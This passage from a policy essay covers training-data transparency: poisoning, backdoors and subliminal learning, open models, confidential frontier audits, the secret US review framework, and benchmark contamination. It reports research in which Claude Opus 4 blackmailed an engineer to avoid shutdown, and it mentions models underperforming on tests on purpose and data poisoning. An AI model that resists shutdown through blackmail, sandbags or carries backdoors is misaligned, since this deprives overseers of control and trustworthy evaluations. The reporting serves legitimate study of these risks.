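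Testers can detect bulk corruption more easily. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned and clean models on the same clean text. They defined the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The damage roughly followed the power law Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. They proved that a would normally be 2 if the training objective varied smoothly with ε, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. In their experiments, however, a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with the model's size and the length of training. So if a developer disclosed only the share of bad data, outsiders could not tell how much harm the data had done. A general performance test would measure that harm directly, but would miss a backdoor that nobody triggered.

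Backdoors are thus the best safety reason for someone to inspect the data itself. A public summary would not help, since nobody will find 250 planted documents in a list of the largest websites. The inspector needs the full text and software to search it, and may still not know what to look for. Publishing more detail could also help attackers, which is the reason Google gave for withholding information about its data. Graf and colleagues lend this concern some support, because they assume an attacker who can test text on publicly released filters before planting it. But they also used public filters and datasets to estimate how much planted text would get through, so openness helps defenders too.

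Sometimes even reading all of the training data would not show what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then used the rest to train a "student" that started as a copy of the same original model. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

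Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also tended to fade when they tested the student with different background instructions from those used in training.

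Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, separately for each size of add-on. The peak at medium sizes disappeared, and the smallest add-ons transmitted the preference best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. Training all the weights did transmit the preference when they used far more data, and other methods that limit how far a model changes also strengthened the effect. The separate tuning makes their evidence more convincing than the original comparison, and their results suggest that the effect is not specific to LoRA.

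Tests can also miss such traits. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of the underlying model, when asked for their favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests.

These experiments mostly concern trivial preferences, and the effect is strongest when teacher and student share the same original model. In a related experiment where the teacher wrote ordinary answers instead of numbers, people and AI judges could often spot traces of its preference by reading the data. Even so, developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and reading that text does not reliably show what a model will learn from it. Outsiders would learn more from knowing which model wrote the text and under what instructions.

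### What researchers can do with open data

Most of these findings come from models whose training data the researchers could control or inspect. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes a family of such models called Olmo. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which included the full pre-training corpus, hundreds of intermediate versions of the models, and tools for looking up which text was used at each step of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the next generation, released with all the code, datasets, intermediate versions and logs needed to reproduce the models. An outsider who notices that such a model has learned a false claim can search for the text it came from, then repeat part of the training without that text to see whether the model still makes the claim. Outsiders can also check whether the training data included test questions.

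Open data also lets researchers build on each other's work. Souly and colleagues used Pythia, another fully open family of models, to restart training from the halfway point and vary the mixture of poisoned and clean text without doing a full training run each time. Tice and colleagues, whose training runs each took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, took their ordinary model from the ones that O'Brien and colleagues had released.

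They also used Olmo 3's published data for safety training, after which their best-behaved model unexpectedly became slightly worse. When they looked at the data, they saw that it dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, not with deception or power-seeking, and they attributed the decline to this mismatch. If the data had come from a closed developer, they could only have guessed at the cause. Similarly, Cloud and colleagues had reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues studied the mechanism in other models because OpenAI doesn't explain how its fine-tuning service works.

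Opponents can correctly reply that fully open models are not at the frontier. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter base model was the best fully open model of its size and beat Apertus 70B, a Swiss model more than twice as large. But it was a few points behind the top open-weight models on many tests. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were themselves six to twelve months behind closed ones.

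Olmo 3 is good evidence that a developer can publish its data and still build a capable model. Like IBM's example, it is weaker evidence of what a frontier company would lose by doing so.

A more serious problem is that findings from small models may not apply to large ones. The largest models in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and training models to follow instructions removed more of the poison's effect from larger ones, but the number of documents needed for a backdoor stayed about the same. With such mixed trends, nobody can extrapolate to a frontier model with much confidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore gives priority to experiments on how realistic changes to training data affect frontier models. Outsiders cannot do this work while only the developers have the data. The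 gap between open and frontier models is a reason to give some researchers access to the data, though not necessarily to publish it.

### Which aims require publication

Few of these aims require a developer to publish the data itself. Scientific research comes closest to requiring it, because researchers who can't inspect a dataset can't fully repeat each other's work. Fully open models already meet much of this need. A frontier developer could also let outside researchers run supervised experiments on its data, although others would find it hard to check their results.

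Authors and people worried about their personal details need answers about their own works or details, which neither a general public summary nor a regulator's private inspection would give them. The narrowed version of California's AB 412 would have served authors better, because it let them ask about their own works. Developers should also state publicly how they acquired their data, including whether they took copies from pirate websites. A law would probably have to require this, since a company that had used pirated copies would be unlikely to volunteer it. Developers should also publish how much their filters removed from each language or dialect, because a regulator cannot think of every group that a filter might disadvantage.

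For safety, developers should publish what kinds of material they filtered out, how much, and how they tested the filter, and say which models wrote their synthetic data. Readers need this information to assess a claim that better data made a model safer, and publishing it would save a rival little work. This recommendation doesn't extend to the removed documents themselves. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the text they had filtered out as a precaution. Searching for poisoned documents requires the whole dataset, but a developer can give an evaluator confidential access to it.

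## The case for confidential checks by auditors and governments

An outsider with confidential access could check far more than whether someone has poisoned the training data. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts routinely examine developers' secrets and publish their conclusions. They agree that companies should publish more, but argue that publication alone can't show whether a developer's safety claims are true, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, if a developer claimed that its model's weights could not be stolen, publishing its security arrangements as proof would help thieves, and few readers could judge the arrangements.

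Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where the public cannot try them. As criminals and hostile states misuse AI, developers may publish less about risks and safeguards. Future systems may combine many models, making it hard to tell from the final answer how the system produced it. A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

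Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business if audits became normal. But other industries have long used confidential checks, so the case does not depend on trusting the authors.

### The comparison with financial audit

A publicly traded company shows its invoices and bank statements to an auditor instead of publishing them all. The auditor compares the company's published accounts with this evidence and with accounting rules, then gives a public opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do much the same with developers' claims about safety and security. The public would get a summary or redacted report, and the full version would go to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also share secrets, under strict terms, with potential buyers and with the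 penetration testers they hire to try to break into their systems.

The comparison with financial auditing is a good answer to developers who say they cannot let outsiders see valuable information. It is less helpful for deciding what standards an auditor should apply, because accounting rules are detailed and public, whereas AI developers have few agreed safety standards. An AI auditor may therefore only be able to check whether a company followed its own policy. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them.

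A well-known weakness of financial auditing is that the audited company usually pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues would require AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

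Financial accounts cover a year that has already ended, but a developer can alter an AI model the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company. An evaluator who tests only one model may judge it safe, but the company might run a version without filters for its own staff, or protect the weights badly. They call judging the whole system by one part an "abstraction error".

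They would leave most of this work to private auditors, commercial and non-profit, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and penalise negligent ones.

### What an auditor could conclude

A company could say it had passed an audit after a few weeks of testing or after years of surveillance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion. The table gives their description of each level, their rough cost estimates, and their January 2026 forecasts of when each level would be feasible.

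| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks, including versions with some safeguards off; the company's statements about training | Tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
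| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems for months; records of decisions and computing power; interviews with staff | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models, over several years; any process or decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
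| AAL-4, very high | Training data, weights and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | New methods of cheating; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this an audit, but they describe it as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That would be a substantial improvement, because an AAL-2 auditor could discover that a company had published only its favourable test results, which readers of a system card could not.

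The forecasts for the upper levels look optimistic because they depend on large investments starting soon, and Brundage and colleagues themselves call AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 apparently infeasible. They include AAL-4 mainly for situations like a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The report does not mention how much the auditor would see, and a company could give the auditor only AAL-1 access and still claim to have kept its promise.

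### Checking training data without publishing it

Confidential audits offer an option between publishing training data and publishing only test results. An auditor could search the training data for test questions and publish only the percentage of questions it found. Readers could then judge whether to trust the model's score, and competitors would learn almost nothing about the data. The auditor could also check that a filter removed what the developer claimed, or that the developer had named every model that generated its synthetic data.

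Audits that are now feasible may not include any of this. Brundage and colleagues mention inspection of training data only at AAL-4. An AAL-3 auditor could presumably ask to inspect the data, because it has the authority to examine any area of concern. An AAL-1 auditor receives the company's own attestations about how it trained the model, and so would know little more about the training than a reader of the system card.

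That seems too late for the simpler checks. An auditor must inspect a great deal to rule out a secret training run, but much less to check whether a dataset contains the questions from one test. Evaluators could ask for the dataset check in an ordinary AAL-1 engagement.

A tester with a held-out test doesn't want to give the developer its questions, and the developer doesn't want to give the tester its data. They may be able to use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip in which a program can process both sides' material without showing it to either. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this for model evaluations, using software called PySyft, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Searching a frontier developer's entire dataset this way would be far more demanding.

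Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, breaches of information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Copyright is not among them, so authors would gain nothing from such audits.

An auditor is much easier to trust when the audit's standard and verdict are public. The United States government recently set up a review of frontier models in which neither is public.

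### The unpublished American framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

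The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These organisations receive a model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

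The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials previewed the framework to these and other large technology companies in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to reveal it to anyone else.

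Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal, cites two people familiar with the meeting who said that some industry members who attended felt they had received little guidance on how the process would work. Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt, but officials were considering whether to include them.

The results are secret too. Nothing requires the government or the companies to publish a review's findings or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". The process may well have been productive, but his remark doesn't reveal what the government tested or found.

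The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything. He learned little more than the names of two officials involved.

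Later in September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request and the two sides reached an agreement on it. But on 30 October the government refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. It reports that the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

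Its list of the withheld records describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The list also includes 28 records, nearly all emails, informing AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, so the government seems to have been clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. It also said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers are nominating organisations that already buy from them.

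The government withheld the framework partly under a FOIA exemption for national security. This is odd because Constantin had reported in August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The order also describes the testing process, but not the framework, as "classified". Officials may have classified the framework later, or the August report may have been wrong. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

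### Critics and defenders of the secrecy

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. People want a second opinion on a developer's safety claims so that they can trust the model, and a review cannot give them one if they never see its criteria, evaluators or results. They may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or a political grudge if it restricts one, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Cato also asks whether a developer would still be liable for a false safety claim if the government had approved the model.

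Cato's description fits an approval process better than it fits the order, which gives the government no power to block a release. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so even a published result would not show whether a model could help to make a biological weapon or resist its developer's control. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) goes further than Cato and alleges that the executive branch is already "deciding which models may be released, when, and to whom".

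Although the framework is described as voluntary, the analysis on Mondaq warns that companies could find participation close to mandatory, because declining might damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Without access to the framework or any list of participants, outsiders cannot tell how free the companies are to refuse.

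Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The executive branch created the framework without new legislation, and the records it withheld include a draft order discussing its legal authority. Keeping a lawyer's draft advice private is normal, but the government could state which laws it relies on without releasing the draft.

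CDT and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, which have seen the rules, while smaller and open-source developers have to guess what they are.

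This harm is limited as long as the framework covers only the most capable closed models, since few small companies build those. It would become serious if officials included open-weight models. Trusted partners may already gain a larger advantage over their rivals than developers do. A security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals can sell a better service, and a rival that wants the same access cannot find out how to qualify.

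The NSA's role worries the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the agency's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, because they already have secure buildings and suitable staff and take no money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the government's standards institute would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

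Her proposal would let in outside experts without exposing any test. But these centres depend for much of their work on the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of the developers. The public would also learn the results only if the government published them.

The administration's defenders have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. National security is a strong reason to keep the tests themselves confidential, because a realistic cyber test may contain a working attack, and a complete set of tests could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But the government could publish a dated version of the framework and replace it when the rules change, as developers do with their system cards, so the ongoing changes are a weak reason to withhold it.

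A Semafor columnist defends keeping the test results secret, though he concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines. He thinks the government has little to hide because the science is so immature, and he compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, when regulators still had decades of learning ahead of them. He thinks the framework is useful mainly because it gives the government an early look at new cyber capabilities, for both attack and defence, and that it makes sense to keep this private.

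The comparison with aviation partly supports publication. Flying became safer in part because investigators published the causes of crashes, so others could learn from them. An immature method needs more experts looking for its mistakes, and the claim that there is little to hide doesn't justify secrecy. The columnist may be right about the purpose of the framework, but if so, a developer that takes part is helping the government prepare, and the public shouldn't treat its participation as evidence that the model is safe.

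### What can reasonably stay secret

Some critics would accept a good deal of secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Cato's writers accept that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but they object to hiding basic information such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it.

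The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, because publishing them would spoil the test and some might be dangerous in themselves. The public loses fairly little when they stay private, as long as someone independent of both the developer and the agency has checked that they are good questions.

Secrecy about the standard is much harder to defend. If nobody knows what a model has to do to be covered, nobody can tell what the government's decision means or whether it treated two companies alike. If officials worry that a developer would adjust its model to score just below a published threshold, they could describe the threshold in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the exact score and the questions secret. Financial audits work similarly. Everyone can read the accounting rules, but the company does not know which invoices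 the auditor will pick.

The verdict should also be public, since a check cannot reassure people who never hear the result. When disclosure is optional, a company can announce a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. The best argument for secrecy is that the framework is voluntary, and developers might stay away if they feared an embarrassing report. The government could reduce that risk by giving developers time to fix a problem before it publishes the details. Meanwhile, it could at least say which models it had examined, for how long, and that it had tested only their cyber capabilities.

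Protect Democracy's lawsuit may show whether seven pages of rules contain anything as sensitive as the tests. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read the records in private and order the government to release anything it withheld without good reason.

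## Can test results be understood without knowing the training data?

The most serious objection to keeping training data private is that nobody can interpret a test score without it. A score on a coding test with 500 bugs matters mainly for what it suggests about the model's ability to fix the millions of bugs that are not in the test. If the model was trained on those 500 bugs, or on close imitations of them, its score is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest, and a reader who knows nothing about the training data cannot tell how poor. An auditor who counted the test questions in the training data would answer this objection.

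### Exact copies

Test questions can get into training data without anyone cheating. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe several ways this happens. Researchers often post their tests on public websites, where a developer's crawler collects them. Some tests reuse material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Running a test through a company's online service also sends the company the questions, which it may store and later train on.

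Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 400 of them also appear in a model's training data. The model answers 90% of those 400 correctly and 60% of the other 600. That makes 360 + 360 = 720 correct answers, so the developer publishes a score of 72%, although the model scored only 60% on the questions it was not trained on. A rival model that was trained on none of the questions and scored 65% would look worse, but it would probably do better on new questions.

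The clean score can mislead as well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that easy questions are more likely to turn up in training data than hard ones written by specialists, so the 600 unseen questions may be harder. In that case, memory would explain only part of the 30-point gap. A tester could check this by giving the test to a model that had seen none of the questions. If that model also did better on the other 400, those questions were easier.

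Experiments confirm that training on copies of a test can raise scores considerably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model averaged 42% across six tests when trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and 53% when trained on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of all six tests. Zhang and colleagues also cite a real case, in which OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outsider then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the more recent ones.

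### Paraphrases

A developer can delete every exact copy of the test questions and still leave paraphrases in the training data. The preprint *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such paraphrases in the training data of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's fully open model. The researchers used software that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They embedded 1% of the pre-training data and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes of text, and compared it with questions from several tests. An AI model then judged whether the closest matches asked for the same thing, and the researchers checked 190 examples by hand.

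Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one equivalent in the data, as did 76% of the harder problems in a test drawn from Codeforces. The researchers also found exact copies of 70% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in the reinforcement-learning data, even though the Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score and had taken the usual steps to remove test questions.

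To measure how equivalent questions in the training data affect scores, the researchers used MuSR, a reasoning test for which they had found none. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the 250 questions. Its score rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half it had not seen. Its score hardly changed on a different test of the same kind of reasoning, so the model had apparently become better at MuSR but not at reasoning.

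They then tried a smaller amount, mixing 500 rewritten questions into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Compared with a model trained on ordinary examples alone, Olmo 3 scored 17 percentage points higher on the questions they had rewritten and 11 points higher on the others. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed similar gains. So in the invented example, even the clean score of 60% could be too high, because the model might have learned how to handle this test from the 400 questions it had seen.

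These experiments are stronger evidence that paraphrases can inflate scores than of how much they do so for frontier models. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version made the model worse. The researchers based the size of the smaller dose on MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that equivalents are very common, but also used it for MuSR, which had no equivalents. The training examples also included worked solutions by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may account for part of the gain. One of the MBPP problems asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might teach, so it seems odd to call a model contaminated because it learned to do that.

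### Practice on the same kind of task

A model can also benefit from practising a type of task, even if nothing in its training data resembles a particular test question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this practice can make comparisons between models very misleading. They do not regard it as cheating, since developers have good reasons to train a model to answer questions.

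They tested 56 base models, which have gone through pre-training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers started to report mixing material that resembled test tasks into their pre-training data. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

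A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to pre-train it, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. θ was 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

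The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice questions and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance. The older models had improved far more, which suggests that the newer ones had already received much of this kind of training.

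Another experiment helps to rule out memorised questions as the explanation. On the tests ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually check which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options as a list. Newer models had almost no advantage under this method. When the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. They had improved at multiple choice, apparently without gaining more knowledge.

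With the correction proposed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, a tester can give every model the same practice without finding out how its developer trained it. They compare this to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The correction also worked on five newer tests and on 36 chat models.

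The correction has practical limits, however. The tester must be able to fine-tune every model, which developers of closed models may not allow. The tester also needs enough practice material, and for a test on biological weapons that material would itself be dangerous. Whether to apply the correction also depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing a model to use as it is should care about the uncorrected score, since the company will benefit from any practice the model has had. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the corrected score, because a determined attacker could give the model extra practice too.

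### SWE-bench Verified

Frontier models have also seen test questions in training. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each bug, and hidden software tests check whether the fix works. For a while, most AI developers reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores.

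OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required adding an option with a particular name, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had information about this option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each bug for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the description, for some bugs. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the repair, down to the line numbers, from a bug's identification number alone.

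The audit shows that all three models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how many, or how much this raised their scores. GPT-5 also had access to the answers when it generated its questions, so the questions could have revealed them, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI could have searched its own training data for the 500 bugs, but the post gives no figures from such a search.

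Another serious fault in the test made the effect of the contamination worse. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found material flaws in 59% of them. Many of the flawed problems rejected correct repairs, for example because a function did not have the same name as in the original repair. A model that remembered the original repair could pass such a check, while a better programmer who had never seen it would fail. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, now labels the test "Flawed".

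### Errors in opposite directions

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, and therefore more dangerous on a test of dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues give the example of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had reported a breakthrough in Claude's performance on such exercises. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" broken exercises by producing memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues infer that overlap between the training data and the exercises contributed significantly to the breakthrough, but Transluce's finding alone does not establish how much of the improvement came from memory.

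This kind of error can lead a developer to restrict a model that security teams could have used safely, and it makes later warnings less believable. But memorised knowledge can still be harmful. If a model has memorised an attack on common software, a criminal can get that attack from it, even if the model could never break into a system that its training data didn't cover.

Contamination makes a model look better behaved on a safety test. Anthropic used to test its models in an invented situation where an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

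A perfect test score may not mean much if the model was trained on situations similar to those in the test. In the technical post *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented situations that resembled those in tests of misbehaviour, with responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. However, training on situations close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to prevent it.

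They also found a better method, which was to train the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives good advice. This achieved the same improvement on the tests with about a tenth of the data or less, and the model did better in the broader audit.

Anthropic had used the riskier method on two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained in this way. But in situations unlike those in its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only the blackmail scores would have thought the two models about equally safe, whereas one sentence about the training data would have been enough to raise doubts.

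The safety-test error is usually worse for the public because it can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. It is also harder to find. Anthropic had generated new situations instead of copying the test, so a search for the test's wording would probably have found nothing.

### Overlap statistics

Readers can allow for these errors without seeing the training data if they know a few facts about how it relates to the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that whenever a developer reports a score on a public test, it should publish either the training data or a measure of its overlap with the test, much as a statistician publishes a margin of error.

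They checked the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Of the nine that met their minimum standard, four had open training data, so anyone could measure the overlap, and five came with overlap figures and a description of the method. Three of those five developers (Writer, Alibaba and Apple) supplied some or all of this information only after the researchers asked. The other 21 had published test scores without adequate information on overlap. The 2025 Transparency Index found no company that disclosed it adequately.

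Most developers that measure overlap use n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and 13 is a common choice for n. A program lists all the n-grams in the test and searches the training data for them. The developer must then decide how much matching text counts as overlap. For instance, a 12-word sentence contains ten three-word runs. Suppose three of them also occur in the training data and together cover seven words. The overlap is 30% if the developer counts runs and 58% if it counts words. If any match is enough, the whole sentence counts as overlapping.

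Developers also differ in what they search for. For GPT-4, OpenAI picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each test question and looked for any of them in the training data. Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3.1 and set a different threshold for each test. So a reported overlap of 10% at one company may mean something quite different from 10% at another.

N-gram matching misses translations, summaries and paraphrases, including nearly everything that Spiesberger and colleagues were looking for. It also raises false alarms, because a test and a training set may share a stock phrase or a quotation from the news. Even an accurate overlap figure is not enough. In the invented example, a reader who knew that 40% of the questions overlapped would have reason to distrust the 72% score, but couldn't tell that the model scored 60% on the questions that didn't overlap. Developers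 should publish both the overlap figure and the score on the clean questions, as OpenAI did for several tests of GPT-4.

A voluntary rule would penalise honesty, because a developer that reports overlap between its training data and a test may look worse than a rival that never checked. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the copied puzzles only because the Allen Institute publishes its data, and they warn readers not to assume that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. That risk is a good reason to require overlap figures from every developer that advertises a test score.

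### Held-out and newly written tests

A tester who never publishes the questions can largely keep exact copies out of the training data, whatever the developer does with that data. But other experts then cannot check the questions for flaws. OpenAI paid engineers to review every problem in SWE-bench Verified before releasing the test, and the review still missed many flaws. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. Similar mistakes in a private test could remain undiscovered for years. To test a closed model, the tester also needs a reliable promise that the developer will not keep the questions.

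Keeping test questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from training on the same kind of task. In the experiment with the smaller dose, Olmo 3 gained 11 points on questions it had never seen in any form.

Newly written questions have a similar advantage, because a model cannot have memorised questions that did not exist when it was trained. They lose this advantage as soon as developers train new models on more recent data. Some testers replace their questions regularly, but this is expensive and makes it hard to compare scores from different years.

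A cheaper option is to change an existing test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76% of the original tasks but only 63% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 68%. These drops suggest both models had learned to handle the familiar versions, but some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

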